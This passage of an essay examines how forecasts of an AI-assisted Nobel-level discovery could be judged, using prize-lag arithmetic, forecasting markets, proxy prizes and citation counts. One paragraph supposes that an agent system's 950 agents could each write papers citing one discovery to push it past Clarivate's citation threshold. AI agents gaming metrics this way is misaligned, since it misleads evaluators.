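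A forecaster who writes "by 2030" also has to say what must happen by then. Under §5 of the statutes, a prize-awarding body that finds no work good enough can reserve the prize money until the following year, as the medicine committee did before it rewarded Johannes Fibiger. The Academy could therefore announce the 2030 chemistry prize in October 2031. That announcement might fulfill a forecast about "the 2030 prize", but it would come too late for a forecast about a prize announced by the end of 2030.

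Clark avoided this trouble by setting a date only for the discovery, not for the prize, so hardly anything can prove him wrong. His forecast could come true in any October from now on, and it fails for certain only once everyone who could be honoured for such a discovery has died. The oldest person to win a Nobel Prize, according to Firstpost, was the chemist John Goodenough, at 97. A 25-year-old doctoral student with her name on a paper in April 2027 would reach that age in 2099. People would stop waiting long before then, but Clark didn't say when the forecast should count as failed.

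### The chance of a prize by a given year

For any year in between, a forecaster can estimate the chance of a prize from three quantities:

- p(t), the chance that the discovery comes in year t
- w, the chance that a committee ever rewards it, which includes the chance that somebody who can take the credit is still alive when it does
- F(k), the share of prizes that arrive within k years of the discovery

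To get the chance of a prize by year Y, multiply the three together for each year in which the discovery might come, and add up the results:

P(prize by Y) = Σ p(t) × w × F(Y − t), for every year t up to Y

F describes only discoveries that eventually win. Since w already accounts for those that never do, a forecaster who also lowers F for them would count them twice.

In an example with invented numbers, an AI and its human colleagues are certain to make a Nobel-level discovery in 2027 (p(2027) = 1), half of such discoveries ever win (w = 0.5), and 5% of prizes arrive within three years of the discovery (F(3) = 0.05). The chance of a prize by 2030 is then 1 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%, even though a forecast of the discovery would be correct.

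The invented 5% is slightly too high. Five of the 126 science prizes since 1985 (4%) came within three years, so the chance falls to 2%. The table repeats the calculation for later years, still assuming that the discovery is certain to happen in 2027 and that w = 0.5. One column uses the shares for prizes since 1985, and the other uses the 22 laureates of 2024 to 2026.

| Prize by | Wait | Chance, from prizes since 1985 | Chance, from the 2024 to 2026 laureates |
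|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3 years | 2% | 5% |
| 2032 | 5 years | 4% | 5% |
| 2037 | 10 years | 7% | 5% |
| 2047 | 20 years | 23% | 7% |
| 2057 | 30 years | No count | 27% |
| 2067 | 40 years | No count | 48% |

The top three figures in the last column all rest on Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, so they deserve little weight. The lower figures rest on more laureates, since 12 of the 22 waited 30 years or less and all but John Hopfield waited 40 or less. Even so, the chance of a prize for the 2027 discovery doesn't pass one in four until the middle of the century, and it can never exceed 50%, because of w.

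The date of the discovery is uncertain too. Sam Rodriques of FutureHouse expects one "by 2030 at the latest". Suppose he is right, and the discovery is equally likely to come in each year from 2027 to 2030. A discovery in 2027 would have three years to win a prize by the end of 2030, and one in 2028 would have two. One in 2030 would miss that year's nominations unless it came in January. Since 1985, two prizes have come within one year of the discovery, none after exactly two years, and three after three years. The formula then gives a chance of about 0.9% that the discovery wins a prize by the end of 2030, so even if Rodriques is right, there will almost certainly be no prize by then to confirm it. By 2035 the chance would be about 5%, if the share of prizes rises steadily between the five-year and ten-year counts.

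### How far could the inputs be wrong?

Nobody has measured w. It is zero or very close to it for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and close to zero for claim A, an AI as the laureate, unless the Nobel bodies change or reinterpret the rules. For chemists such as Omar Yaghi, who direct the AI themselves, w should be about the same as for any other chemist. It also depends on age. If the wait is the recent median of 29 years, a discoverer aged 40 has to live to 69, as most people in rich countries do, but one aged 65 has to live to 94, which most people don't.

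F could be too low for AI, if its discoveries tend to win as quickly as AlphaFold did. Suppose 90% of them eventually won, and a quarter of those prizes came within three years, six times the rate since 1985. A discovery made in 2027 would then have a 22.5% chance of winning by 2030. With w still at 90%, an even chance would require 56% of the prizes to come within three years, about 14 times the rate on record. Someone can believe that, but they need an argument about how committees behave, not just about how much AI will improve.

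An optimist has a better reply: the formula covers a single discovery, while AI may produce many. If ten Nobel-level discoveries came in 2027, each with a 2% chance of a prize by 2030, the chance that at least one of them won would be about 18%. It would take about 35 such discoveries to raise the chance to 50%. This calculation treats the discoveries as independent, but they would compete with one another, and with everything already in the queue, for three prizes a year, so the true chance would be lower. Still, more discoveries would make a prize by 2030 more likely, which matters for people such as Dario Amodei who expect many.

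### What a missing prize proves

Suppose that by 2035 no Nobel committee has rewarded an AI-assisted discovery made before 2030. How strongly this suggests that the forecasters were wrong depends on how likely a prize would have been by then if they were right.

Suppose a forecaster is 50% sure that the discovery happened by 2030, and accepts the 5% chance of a prize by 2035 if it did. Out of 1,000 such cases, 500 would have no discovery and so no prize. The other 500 would have a discovery, and 25 of those would have a prize by 2035. That leaves 975 cases without a prize, and the discovery happened in 475 of them. If there is no prize by 2035, the forecaster's confidence should therefore fall from 50% to 475/975, or 48.7%.

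In general, if p is the starting confidence and q the chance of a prize given the discovery, then the confidence after a year with no prize is

p × (1 − q) / (1 − p × q)

When q is small, this is almost the same as p. If no prize came in October 2028, the first real opportunity for an April 2027 discovery, that would be even weaker evidence against Clark's forecast. With a one-year share of 1.6% and w = 0.5, q is 0.8%, and the 50% falls to 49.8%.

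Even a long wait without a prize is only weak evidence against the forecast. After 20 years, q is 23%, and the lack of a prize lowers the forecaster's 50% to 43.5%. However long the wait, q can rise only as far as w, because half of such discoveries never win, so the forecaster would end at 33%. An autonomous discovery, the kind Hiroaki Kitano's challenge is for, has no obvious human to honour and is less likely to win, so the lack of a prize is even weaker evidence. If its w is 0.1, the forecaster's 50% would fall only to 47.4%, even if no prize ever came.

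A forecast of many discoveries is easier to test. If the 35 discoveries of 2027 were real and each had a 7% chance of a prize within ten years, the chance that none had won by 2037 would be about 8%. Someone who had thought it 50% likely that the discoveries were real would then lower that to about 7%. This calculation again assumes that the prizes are independent, which makes the test look stronger than it is. Still, a decade with no prize for AI-assisted work would count heavily against a forecast of a great many discoveries, and only slightly against Clark's.

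A prize is stronger evidence about the forecast than the absence of one. If the Academy rewarded a 2027 discovery in 2040, nobody could sensibly claim that the work was below Nobel standard. A judge would still have to show that an AI was part of the team. The citation might not mention one, so the judge would have to look at the original paper or at what the discoverers had said about their methods, and they may not have kept careful notes on which ideas came from the AI.

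### When will "an AI win a Nobel prize"?

On the forecasting site Metaculus, users spread their probability over possible dates, and the site combines their answers into a community prediction. The question *When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?* opened there in March 2022. In July 2025, it had 69 forecasters and a median date of June 2039. Their combined forecast gave a 25% chance of a win by late November 2029, a 75% chance by 2081, and a 13.6% chance that it would come after 2199 or never.

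By November 2025 the median was December 2041, according to the list of similar questions beside another Metaculus question, citizen's *When will a Nobel Prize be awarded for COVID19-related accomplishments?* (2021). The forecast's own page, as saved in June 2026, gives June 2039 again, but it may be an old snapshot, because its figures match those of July 2025 except for one additional forecaster. December 2041 is therefore probably the more recent median.

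It is hard to tell which event these numbers refer to. Read literally, the question's title describes claim A, in which the AI itself is the laureate. Metaculus kept the question open after AlphaFold's developers won in October 2024, so it evidently does not count a prize for building an AI. The title is less clear about whether a prize to people for a discovery that an AI made for them would count, though a newspaper might well call that an AI's Nobel. The title also isn't limited to science, so an AI could in principle win the literature prize for a novel, which would not need experimental confirmation first.

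Even on the literal reading, the date depends on ability, rules and lag. An AI must do work that deserves a prize (p in the formula), the Nobel bodies must accept a machine as a laureate (part of w), and a committee must get round to making the award (F). Two people can both answer 2039 even though one expects the discovery in 2028 and a slow Academy, and the other expects it in 2037 and a quick one. The probability after 2199 likewise reflects both the view that AI will stall and the view that it will succeed but the Academy will never give it a prize. When the median moved by two and a half years, the change alone couldn't show whether forecasters had become less impressed by AI or had taken into account what §4 describes.

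The early dates are especially hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. Suppose that a discovery in 2027 was certain and that an AI was certain to be eligible. By late November 2029, one more October would have passed than the calendar minimum requires, but 1.6% of prizes come within two years. The community gave the whole event 25%. The median is also hard to reconcile with the evidence. Since 1985, about 20% of prizes have come within 12 years (interpolating between the ten-year and twenty-year shares). Under the same assumptions, a single discovery in 2027 would therefore have about a 20% chance of a prize by 2039, yet the community gave 50%.

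To defend the median, a forecaster would have to believe that machines will be eligible, and that either several discoveries will come almost at once or committees will reward AI's work several times faster than they have rewarded anyone else's. Some of the 70 may believe this, but many probably answered an easier question, about when AI will be good enough to deserve a prize, and gave little thought to the committee.

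Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on user-written questions, were much less confident. They gave an AI a 29% chance of winning a Nobel Prize before 2050 and a nonhuman a 46% chance of winning one by 2100, according to the related questions listed with *What will be true about the 2025 Nobel Prize Laureates?* Metaculus users put the chance of an AI winning above 50% by the early 2040s. The two groups may have defined the event differently, but if they meant the same event, their estimates disagree by a factor of about two.

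Some traders noticed the ambiguity. In the comments on *Will a Nobel prize be awarded for the invention of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), one argued that three outcomes are different bets: an AI becomes a laureate, its creators win for what it discovered, or they win for inventing it. Separate questions would be more useful than a combined one. Forecasters could estimate when experts will accept that an AI has made a discovery of this standard, whether any Nobel body will name an AI as a laureate before some date, and how long the prize takes for accepted discoveries. A reader could then combine the answers using the formula and see which had changed.

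### A question that resolved cleanly

A forecasting question about AlphaFold went much better. Metaculus' *Will the creators of any iteration of AlphaFold win a Nobel Prize* before 2030 drew 45 forecasters and resolved Yes. Manifold had a question with the same title, and its rules made the answer easy to settle. It would resolve Yes if, by 31 December 2029, the official Nobel website listed AlphaFold's creators as winners in any category, "specifically for their contributions to their iteration of AlphaFold".

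One trader asked whether it would count if a creator won for something else, such as a different AI model or a book that won the literature prize. Another pointed him to the clause, and he conceded that it was "pretty clear". The market stood at 43% in September 2024, and the question was settled on 9 October, when Google DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis & John Jumper awarded Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (2024) announced the award.

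The question was easy to settle because, by the time anyone asked it, the discovery had been made and the discoverers were living people named on the paper. That made p equal to 1 and left no doubt about eligibility. The remaining uncertainty was whether a committee would choose the discovery and how soon. The AI-Nobel question leaves all of this open and also involves a change in the rules.

The AlphaFold market also shows why the formula shouldn't be trusted too far. Based on the record since 1985, a three-year-old discovery that was sure to win eventually had about a 10% chance, as of September 2024, of winning by the end of 2029. Traders said 43%, and they were closer. They knew things about AlphaFold that a base rate leaves out, such as how many biologists were already using it. For a discovery nobody has made yet, the shares are a sensible starting point because nothing else is known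 about it. Once the discovery exists, its details should count for more.

Forecasters have also overestimated the wait. The COVID-19 question on Metaculus opened in April 2021, and 30 people answered it. Their median forecast was August 2027, and they put a 25% chance on a prize before 18 November 2023. The prize came on 2 October 2023, when the Nobel Assembly honoured Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman for changes to RNA that made the vaccines possible.

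Karikó and Weissman had published their key result in 2005, so this prize came after 18 years, although it looks like a prize within three. The question was about "accomplishments" related to COVID-19, which could include old work that had become important in the pandemic. A forecast about AI worded as loosely could come true in the same way. If the Academy honoured somebody in 2029 for a method from 2012 that modern AI depends on, an enthusiast could claim that the forecast of an AI Nobel had come true, but the prize would not be evidence that AI had discovered anything.

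A question tied to a prize also depends on the prize's survival. In 2021 Metaculus asked when the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots that try to pass as human, would give its silver medal to an AI that passed the Turing test (*When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, 2021). The community's median was July 2031, but the question resolved as ambiguous in March 2025, probably because the contest had not run since 2019. The Nobel Prize is far more secure, but a question that may stay open until 2200 depends on both the Nobel Foundation and Metaculus lasting that long.

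### Who has a reason to get it right?

A forecaster on Metaculus gets a score when a question resolves. The AI-Nobel question closes to forecasts in 2100 and is due to resolve by 1 January 2200. If an AI wins before then, the scores arrive early. Someone who correctly forecasts that no AI ever will might not be scored until about 177 years after the question opened, long after their death.

In principle this pulls the forecasts towards early dates. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which rewards people for putting a lot of probability on what happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of an AI laureate between 2030 and 2070, spread evenly over those years, and a 70% chance of a later one or none. Her honest median is after 2070. But if she cares only about points she will receive by 2070, any probability she puts on a later laureate or none earns her nothing. Her best strategy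 is then to spread all her probability evenly between 2030 and 2070, which moves the median of her forecast to 2050 even though her beliefs about AI haven't changed.

Few people probably do this sum for a question with no money attached, and inattention probably distorts the forecast more. Only 70 people have answered the Nobel question on Metaculus, compared with about 1,700 for the question about when the first "weakly general" AI will appear, and a few careless answers can shift the result in a group that small. One of the site's scores also uses only the forecasts standing at a set moment. For the Nobel question that was 28 March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so updating an answer since then has not changed that score.

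Forecasting competitions with prize money cover questions that are settled soon. The *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, from the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, offered $10,000 for forecasts about a single year and ranked entrants from a snapshot taken on 17 January. Good forecasters therefore have more reason to work on this year's elections than on what the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences will do in 2081.

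Markets have a different weakness, because a long bet ties up the stake. Suppose a trader could earn 5% a year on other bets. A share that pays 1 in 2050 is then worth only about 0.31 to her in 2026, even if she is certain it will pay. If she were certain that no AI will win before 2050, she would still have no reason to bet on "no" until the price of "yes" rose above 69%. Manifold's 29% could therefore be far too high and she would not bet against it. She could sell before 2050 if other people came round to her view, but this works much less well in a small market where hardly anybody trades than in a busy one, such as the market for shares in large companies.

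People who write forecasting questions know about the long wait, but they set short deadlines anyway. A Manifold question on whether physicists would win for uniting quantum mechanics with gravity, *Will a Nobel Prize in Physics be given for progress*, had a deadline of 1 January 2026. Its author acknowledged that the usual wait is a couple of decades, but added, "I do not want a market with too long of a time horizon". Traders put the probability at 1.6%. That figure is sensible, but it carries almost no information about quantum gravity, because even if a breakthrough had happened in those years, it would very probably not have won a prize by the deadline.

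A single outcome would not show who forecasts well, even if everyone lived to see it. If one person gives an AI-assisted discovery a 70% chance of an eventual prize and another gives it 60%, and the prize comes, the evidence favours the first forecaster by only 7 to 6. Finding out who is better calibrated would require comparing their forecasts on many questions, and the first AI Nobel is only one.

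Questions about the rules avoid most of these difficulties. Forecasters could be asked whether the Nobel Foundation will amend §4 to admit AI systems by the end of 2030, or whether any prize-awarding body will have named an AI system as a laureate by then. Public records would settle both questions, so the forecasts could be scored within a few years. Both answers will very probably be no, but a community that put the chance of yes at 15% would show that it sees a real chance of the rules changing, and one that put it at 1% would have trouble defending a one-in-four chance of an AI laureate by 2029. Neither question covers whether an AI has made a Nobel-level discovery, which someone would still have to judge without waiting for the prize.

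## Can other prizes or citation counts stand in for the Nobel?

Somebody who has to mark a forecast for 2030 right or wrong can't wait until 2050 for the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. They could look to other prizes, which honour much of the same science, or to databases that count how often researchers cite a paper. Either would be a proxy, a quicker measure used in place of the Nobel. Four things decide how good a proxy is:

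- Speed: how many years pass between the discovery and the verdict.
- Hit rate: what share of the people or works chosen go on to win a Nobel.
- Miss rate: what share of Nobel-winning work the proxy had not picked out beforehand.
- Credit: whether a discovery made by an AI could count at all.

People often confuse the share of Nobel laureates who had already won another prize with the share of that prize's winners who go on to a Nobel, which makes the prize look like a much better proxy than it is. Almost 70% of the medicine laureates of 1983 to 2012 had already won a Gairdner Award, a Canadian prize for medical research, according to *Who is who in cardiovascular research?* The figure comes from *Bibliometric analysis of Nobelists' awards and landmark papers in physiology or medicine*, in which Ye, Xing and colleagues (2013) suggested treating the award as a wind vane for the Nobel. But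 only about a quarter of Gairdner winners, roughly 100 of more than 400, have gone on to a Nobel. The two figures differ because there are many more Gairdner winners than medicine laureates. A discovery that wins a Gairdner tomorrow therefore has a chance of a Nobel nearer to 25% than to 70%.

### The Lasker Awards

The Lasker Awards, American prizes for medical research, go to living people, and nobody can nominate themselves, according to the University of Illinois' *Lasker Award*. Under the Lasker Foundation's *award nominations* (2026), organisations can win only the award for public service, so an AI company could not win a Lasker for a discovery. Nominators must also state who else deserves credit for the work, and the foundation returns any nomination that leaves this out.

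Winners of the Lasker basic research award go on to win a Nobel more often than winners of most other well-known prizes. The University of Cincinnati's *The Lasker Awards* (2004) reported that more than half of the award's winners since 1962 had later won the medicine Nobel. *Albert Lasker Award for Basic Medical Research*, which lists winners up to 2025, puts the share at almost 50%. Of the 47 people who won the award from 2000 to 2021, 21 (45%) now have a Nobel, and 14 (30%) received it within five years of the Lasker.

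The figure is lower across all Lasker Awards. SourceWatch's *Albert and Mary Lasker Foundation* counts 87 Nobel laureates among more than 300 winners, or at most 29%. Those winners include recipients of the public service award, which went to the actor Michael J. Fox in 2026, according to Live Science's *'America's Nobel' prizes go to sleep and hemophilia researchers* (2026). He was honoured for his advocacy for people with Parkinson's disease, a kind of work the medicine Nobel does not reward.

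The Lasker's weakness is that it is slow. The jury gave the basic award ten times between 2016 and 2026, and only the 2023 award, for AlphaFold, was for work less than ten years old. The 2026 award was for the discovery in the late 1990s of a brain chemical that keeps people awake. A forecaster who uses the Lasker instead of the Nobel usually gets an answer after about 20 years rather than 30, which is still far too late.

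### Wolf, Gairdner and Breakthrough

The Wolf Prize, awarded in Israel since 1978, matters most for physics and chemistry. It usually goes to one to three named people. Of the 48 people who won the Wolf physics prize up to 2010, 22 (46%) later won a Nobel, though only eight did so within five years. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking shared the 1988 prize. Penrose won his Nobel 32 years later, after Hawking had died.

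Henri Kagan, Ryoji Noyori and Barry Sharpless shared the 2001 Wolf Prize in Chemistry. Noyori and Sharpless won the Nobel that same year, but Kagan did not win it until 2026. Using the Wolf Prize as a proxy for the Nobel would have been right about all three, but it would have taken 25 years to confirm the third.

The Gairdner jury can honour more people for one discovery than a Nobel committee can. In 2016 it chose five scientists for their work on CRISPR, two of whom later won the Nobel. Most medicine laureates who won a Gairdner first did so five to ten years before their Nobel, so the Gairdner usually comes 15 or 20 years after the discovery.

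The Breakthrough Prize, which technology billionaires founded in 2012, is the quickest of the four to reward a discovery and honours the most people. It has no limit of three winners, and its 2025 physics prize went to more than 13,000 researchers at CERN. If 200 people contributed to an AI company's discovery, the judges could honour all of them, which would avoid one of the Nobel's worst problems with AI. Like the other three, the prize has so far gone only to humans.

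| Prize | Usual wait after the discovery | Winners who later won a Nobel | Who can win for a discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasker (basic research) | About 20 years | 45% of 2000–2021 winners | Living individuals |
| Wolf (physics) | About 20 years | 46% of 1978–2010 winners | In practice, one to three people |
| Gairdner | 15 to 20 years | About 25% of all winners | Individuals, sometimes five for one discovery |
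| Breakthrough (life sciences) | From one year to several decades | 21% of 2013–2023 winners | Individuals, with no limit on the number |

The Breakthrough figure leaves out two winners who already had a Nobel. It will rise, because the Breakthrough Prize is young and Nobel committees are slow, but some of the winners may never get a Nobel. The Breakthrough judges are willing to reward theories that no experiment has confirmed, which the Nobel physics committee rarely does. None of the nine theorists who won the first physics prizes in 2012 has a Nobel.

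Winning a Breakthrough Prize, a Gairdner and a Lasker does not guarantee a Nobel. People cite AlphaFold as a case where these prizes came before a Nobel. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won the 2023 Breakthrough Prize, announced 14 months after their main paper, then a Gairdner and a Lasker, and then the 2024 Nobel. But Franz-Ulrich Hartl and Arthur Horwich have won all three prizes and still have no Nobel. They discovered how cells use helper proteins to fold other proteins into shape, and won a Gairdner in 2004, a Lasker in 2011 and a Breakthrough Prize in 2020.

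The juries may not have been wrong about Hartl and Horwich, because deserving work can miss out on a Nobel. The hit rates in the table can therefore understate how often the winners' work was Nobel-level (claim C), and are a fair test only of whether a Nobel followed (claim B).

### What the prizes missed

About ten of the 22 science laureates of 2024 to 2026 had already won at least one of these four prizes. None of the six physics laureates seems to have won a Wolf or a Breakthrough. One of them, Geoffrey Hinton, had a Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, but few people would have taken that as a sign of a coming physics Nobel.

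Juries can also choose different people to honor for the same discovery. The 2021 Lasker for the science behind optogenetics went to Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Dieter Oesterhelt. The 2026 Nobel went to Deisseroth, Hegemann and Georg Nagel; Oesterhelt had died in 2022. A forecast about AI concerns the discovery, so it makes more sense to count this as one hit than as two hits and a miss.

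Prize juries do not judge independently of one another either, so several awards to one person are weaker evidence than they seem. Ma and Uzzi (2018), in *The Scientific Prize Network Predicts Who Pushes the Boundaries of Science*, collected data on 3,062 prizes and more than 10,000 winners. They found that 64% of winners had won at least two prizes and 14% had won five or more, and that prizes had become concentrated among fewer people since 1985. They also linked 2,034 winners to their supervisors and co-authors. Three quarters of these winners belonged to a single connected network, and people whose supervisor had won a prize tended to win more prizes themselves.

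Despite the title, they did not test whether the network could forecast a Nobel. The closest figure they give is for the Clark Medal in economics, where 12 of 23 medallists went on to win a Nobel. They also found that most pairs of prizes are won in either order about equally often, so few prizes reliably lead to a bigger one. For AI, the worry is that people win prizes partly through their ties to other prizewinners, such as a supervisor, which an AI does not have. Hassabis and Jumper worked at a company and still won major prizes quickly, but two people are a very small sample.

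### How Clarivate picks its Citation Laureates

The data company Clarivate makes the best-known attempt to spot Nobel-level work from citations. Every year since 2002, it has named Citation Laureates in medicine, physics, chemistry and economics. Its analysts start with papers that other researchers have cited more than 2,000 times, which make up fewer than 0.02% of the 67 million papers in its database since 1970, according to Clarivate (2026). Mynavi News' *ノーベル賞有力候補22名をクラリベイトが発表、日本からは有機EL研究で九大の安達教授が受賞* (2026) reports that the analysts then weigh each person's contribution, the social impact of the research and the other prizes the person has won.

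The list therefore partly repeats the prizes above. When Clarivate named Hassabis and Jumper in September 2024, they had already won a Breakthrough Prize, a Gairdner Award and a Lasker Award.

By September 2026 the company had named 487 people, and 89 of them had won a Nobel. At least three more won in October, bringing the total to at least 92, or 19%. Michael Woodford shared the economics prize with Robert Hall, according to The Indian Express' *Harvard to KU Leuven* (2026) and other reports. Woodford had been on the list for less than a month, Hall since 2017 and Deisseroth since 2019.

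Clarivate missed fewer laureates than the prizes did. Its lists included 8 of the 10 laureates of 2024 in its four fields, 6 of the 12 in 2025 and at least 3 of the 8 in 2026. That is at least 17 of 30, so it missed at most about 43%. It named some of them long before they won, including Victor Ambros and Gary Ruvkun, whom it listed 16 years before their 2024 Nobel (Society for Scholarly Publishing, 2024).

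Clarivate says it does not try to predict who will win in a particular year, and its lists are not especially quick to recognize research. The 2026 group includes the scientists behind GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, whose research began in the 1980s. AlphaFold was an exception here too. Its main paper had more than 16,000 citations three years after publication.

Without the analysts, the 2,000-citation threshold would be nearly useless for predicting Nobels. About 12,000 papers have passed it, while the three science committees have awarded prizes for about 200 works since 1970. Even if each of those works had produced one such paper, only about one or two in every hundred papers above the threshold would have led to a Nobel.

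### Can citations predict a Nobel?

Citation counts predicted Nobel winners quite well when science was small. Eugene Garfield, who founded the first large citation index, published a list of the 50 most-cited scientists of 1967. According to Clarivate, six already had a Nobel, and ten of the other 44 (23%) later won one, eight of them within a decade.

Gingras and Wallace (2008), in *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners*, found that this method had since stopped working. They ranked the 500 most-cited physicists and the 500 most-cited chemists for each year from 1900 to 2006 and looked for the laureates among them. Up to 1945, a fairly large share of the winners came from the top 20 or 50. After the 1970s, most winners ranked below 500th, so Gingras and Wallace called prediction "almost futile".

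They blamed the growth of science, which has split each discipline into specialties with their own leading researchers. The physicists who won in 2001 for making the Bose-Einstein condensate, a new state of matter, were central figures in their specialty but obscure in physics as a whole. Ranking people within each specialty might help, but there are far more specialties than prizes, and no count can show which specialty the committee will choose next.

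Clarivate's record is consistent with this because its method is different. Gingras and Wallace ranked people by their citations in specialist journals and left out Nature and Science, while Clarivate looks for a single extraordinary paper and then uses human judgement. Wagner, Horlings and Whetsell (2015), in *Do nobel laureates create prize-winning networks?*, support Clarivate's approach. They compared medicine laureates with other scientists in the same field who had a similar h-index, which combines how much someone publishes with how often others cite it. The laureates had written fewer papers but averaged more citations per paper.

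*Citation network centrality* (2019) came closest to testing a citation-based forecast before the prize was announced. It ranked highly cited physicists by their position in the citation network and proposed 12 candidates for the 2019 prize or later ones. James Peebles, who won in 2019, came 11th, but only on a revised list that corrected for the many citations to research on graphene, a form of carbon that was then a very fashionable topic. The study also found that earlier laureates' scores were much like those of other highly cited physicists. One correct name out of 12 is respectable for a simple ranking, but it doesn't make the method reliable enough to depend on.

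### What is wrong with counting citations

Citations take time to accumulate, though this matters less for AlphaFold than for almost any other work. Citation counts also vary by field. Gingras and Wallace scored the physics laureates of 1941 to 2000 on a citation scale where the most-cited physicists score close to 500. Theorists averaged 234 and experimenters 61. Times Higher Education found that papers behind the 2010 economics prize had as few as 147 citations.

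Even in medicine, a high citation threshold misses many laureates' landmark papers. Ye and colleagues found that 23% of 76 landmark papers by medicine laureates had fewer than 400 citations. These counts probably included some citations made after the prize, so the papers may have had even fewer before it.

Some papers are heavily cited because they describe a useful tool. Oliver Lowry's 1951 paper on a method for measuring protein has more than 300,000 citations, and he never won a Nobel. A paper describing an AI system that thousands of laboratories use would also be heavily cited, whether or not the system had discovered anything.

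The threshold is also getting easier to reach. Clarivate counted 6,532 papers with at least 2,000 citations among about 52 million published from 1970 to 2020. The latest figures are about 12,000 among 67 million, so the number of papers that meet the threshold has grown by more than 80% while the database has grown by under 30%. Part of the increase comes from older papers collecting more citations, but scientists are also writing more papers, and AI will help them write even more.

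AI research is a crowded and fashionable field, as graphene was in 2019. A mediocre discovery by a famous AI could attract thousands of citations from people writing about AI, including critics. Citation counts would also be easy to inflate deliberately. The system that Anthropic used to find its enzymes had 950 agents. If each wrote three papers citing the same discovery, and journals in the database accepted them, the discovery would have 2,850 citations and pass Clarivate's first test. Clarivate does filter out excessive self-citation and unusual citation patterns for a separate list of highly cited researchers. It is less clear whether such filters would catch papers by agents that cite one another sparingly.

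Citations have one advantage over every prize, because a paper can be cited no matter who or what wrote it. They could therefore measure the influence of an autonomous AI discovery that has no obvious human to honour. The Citation Laureates lack this advantage because Clarivate names people.

### A verdict within five years

The Breakthrough Prize is the only one of these proxies that is often awarded in time. Its judges have rewarded at least five results that were less than five years old: the detection of the Higgs boson, CRISPR gene editing, gravitational waves, the first image of a black hole, and AlphaFold. All but the black hole image have since featured in a Nobel Prize. That four-in-five rate is far above the prize's overall rate, but it is based on five famous cases.

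A question writer could therefore count the forecast as true if the discovery wins a Breakthrough, Lasker, Gairdner or Wolf prize within five years of publication. Including the slower prizes does no harm and occasionally helps. If a yes under this rule is supposed to mean that a Nobel will follow, it would probably be wrong between a fifth and a half of the time. The lower figure comes from the quick Breakthrough prizes and the higher one from the Lasker's long-run record.

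A no from this rule would be much less reliable. Of the 22 laureates of 2024 to 2026, only Hassabis and Jumper had won any of the four prizes within five years of their key paper, so the rule would have missed the other 20, or 91%. This test is a little unfair, since most of the laureates did their work long before the Breakthrough Prize existed. Among discoveries published since 2012 that have already featured in a Nobel, the rule works for four of five and fails only for IceCube's neutrinos. But that sample favours the rule, because only discoveries that were recognised quickly have had time to win a Nobel.

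Suppose a forecaster is 50% sure that an AI made a Nobel-level discovery in 2027, and by 2032 no such discovery has won any of the four prizes. If the rule catches one such discovery in ten by then, her confidence should fall only to 47%. If the rule catches four in five, her confidence should fall to 17%. Nobody knows which rate is closer for AI, so the rule should be used to settle a question as yes but not as no.

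## Can expert judges or listed problems decide what is Nobel-level?

If no prize has been awarded by the time a forecast falls due, somebody has to judge the importance of the discovery itself. The Nobel bodies already do this under §5 of the Nobel Foundation's statutes, which allows a prize only for work "of such outstanding importance as is manifestly intended by the will". The phrase "the most important discovery" is the closest the will comes to a standard, and it is a relative one, since the best candidate wins however good the others are. §5 adds a minimum but doesn't specify how important a discovery must be to meet it.

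Past decisions don't show where the threshold is either. Under §10, the prize-awarding bodies may not record or disclose any disagreement about an award, so outsiders can't tell which laureates barely won.

Bengt Nordén's criteria of usefulness, impact and opening a door to further understanding are easier to apply. Usefulness can show early, as it did for AlphaFold, but not for a drug that needs long trials. Impact takes longer because it depends on how many laboratories change what they do. Further understanding usually comes last because it depends on what other scientists work out afterwards.

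AI could widen that gap. According to Scientific American, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in 2024 that scientists who rely too much on AI may "produce more but understand less". If they are right, an AI's discovery could meet Nordén's criteria of use and impact for years without opening any door.

Within a few years, experts can usually tell whether a result is correct and new, and whether it answers a question people were already asking. If they judge its importance that early, they have to rely mostly on those points, plus an educated guess about whatever else makes a result important.

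### A market with a one-line rule

The Manifold market *AI: Major scientific discovery by 2030* has almost no standard for what counts. Its rule excludes obscure theorems and technical tasks such as managing fusion, and otherwise requires only "Nobel Prize worth work in a legitimate field". Traders put the chance at 86%.

Commenters argued about whether AI had already made a Nobel-level discovery. One pointed to AlphaFold's Breakthrough Prize as a sign that it was roughly Nobel-worthy. Another proposed resolving the market as yes if AlphaFold won a Nobel or if its odds of winning settled above 95%. A third thought the market should already have paid out, and asked the author to explain why AlphaFold didn't count. Nobody mentioned AlphaFold's Nobel, which was announced in October 2024, so the exchange probably took place before then.

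The price therefore reflected both a forecast about science and a guess about how the author would rule. A trader who saw a 60% chance that the author would count AlphaFold, and a 65% chance of a new discovery by 2030 if the author did not, would have considered 86% the right price. The traders argued only about importance, and none of them asked the harder question about AlphaFold, which is whether the AI made the discovery or was itself the discovery.

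### Comparing discoveries in pairs

Most scientists would struggle to say where "Nobel-level" begins, but they can say which of two discoveries matters more. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen used such comparisons in a 2018 survey for The Atlantic. They might ask a physicist whether the discovery of the neutron was more important than that of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. They recruited 93 physicists from leading university departments, who judged 1,370 pairs of prizewinning discoveries, or about 15 pairs each. Slashdot's *Science is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* quotes their account of the method.

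They dated each discovery by the year it was made, not the year of the prize, according to the blog Nanopolitan (2018). Clancy explains in *Science is getting harder* that they used the answers to score each decade by the chance that a physicist would prefer a random discovery from that decade to a random one from another decade.

The physicists rated prizewinning work from the 1910s to the 1930s highest and work from the first decade of the century low. One early prize, for a better way of lighting lighthouses and buoys, compared poorly with the others, which shows how widely Nobel-winning work varies in importance. A discovery better than that one is Nobel-level in the sense that the Academy once rewarded something weaker, but nobody who forecasts an AI Nobel means that. A test therefore needs to specify how high a discovery must rank among past winners.

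The survey could be adapted for an AI's discovery as follows:

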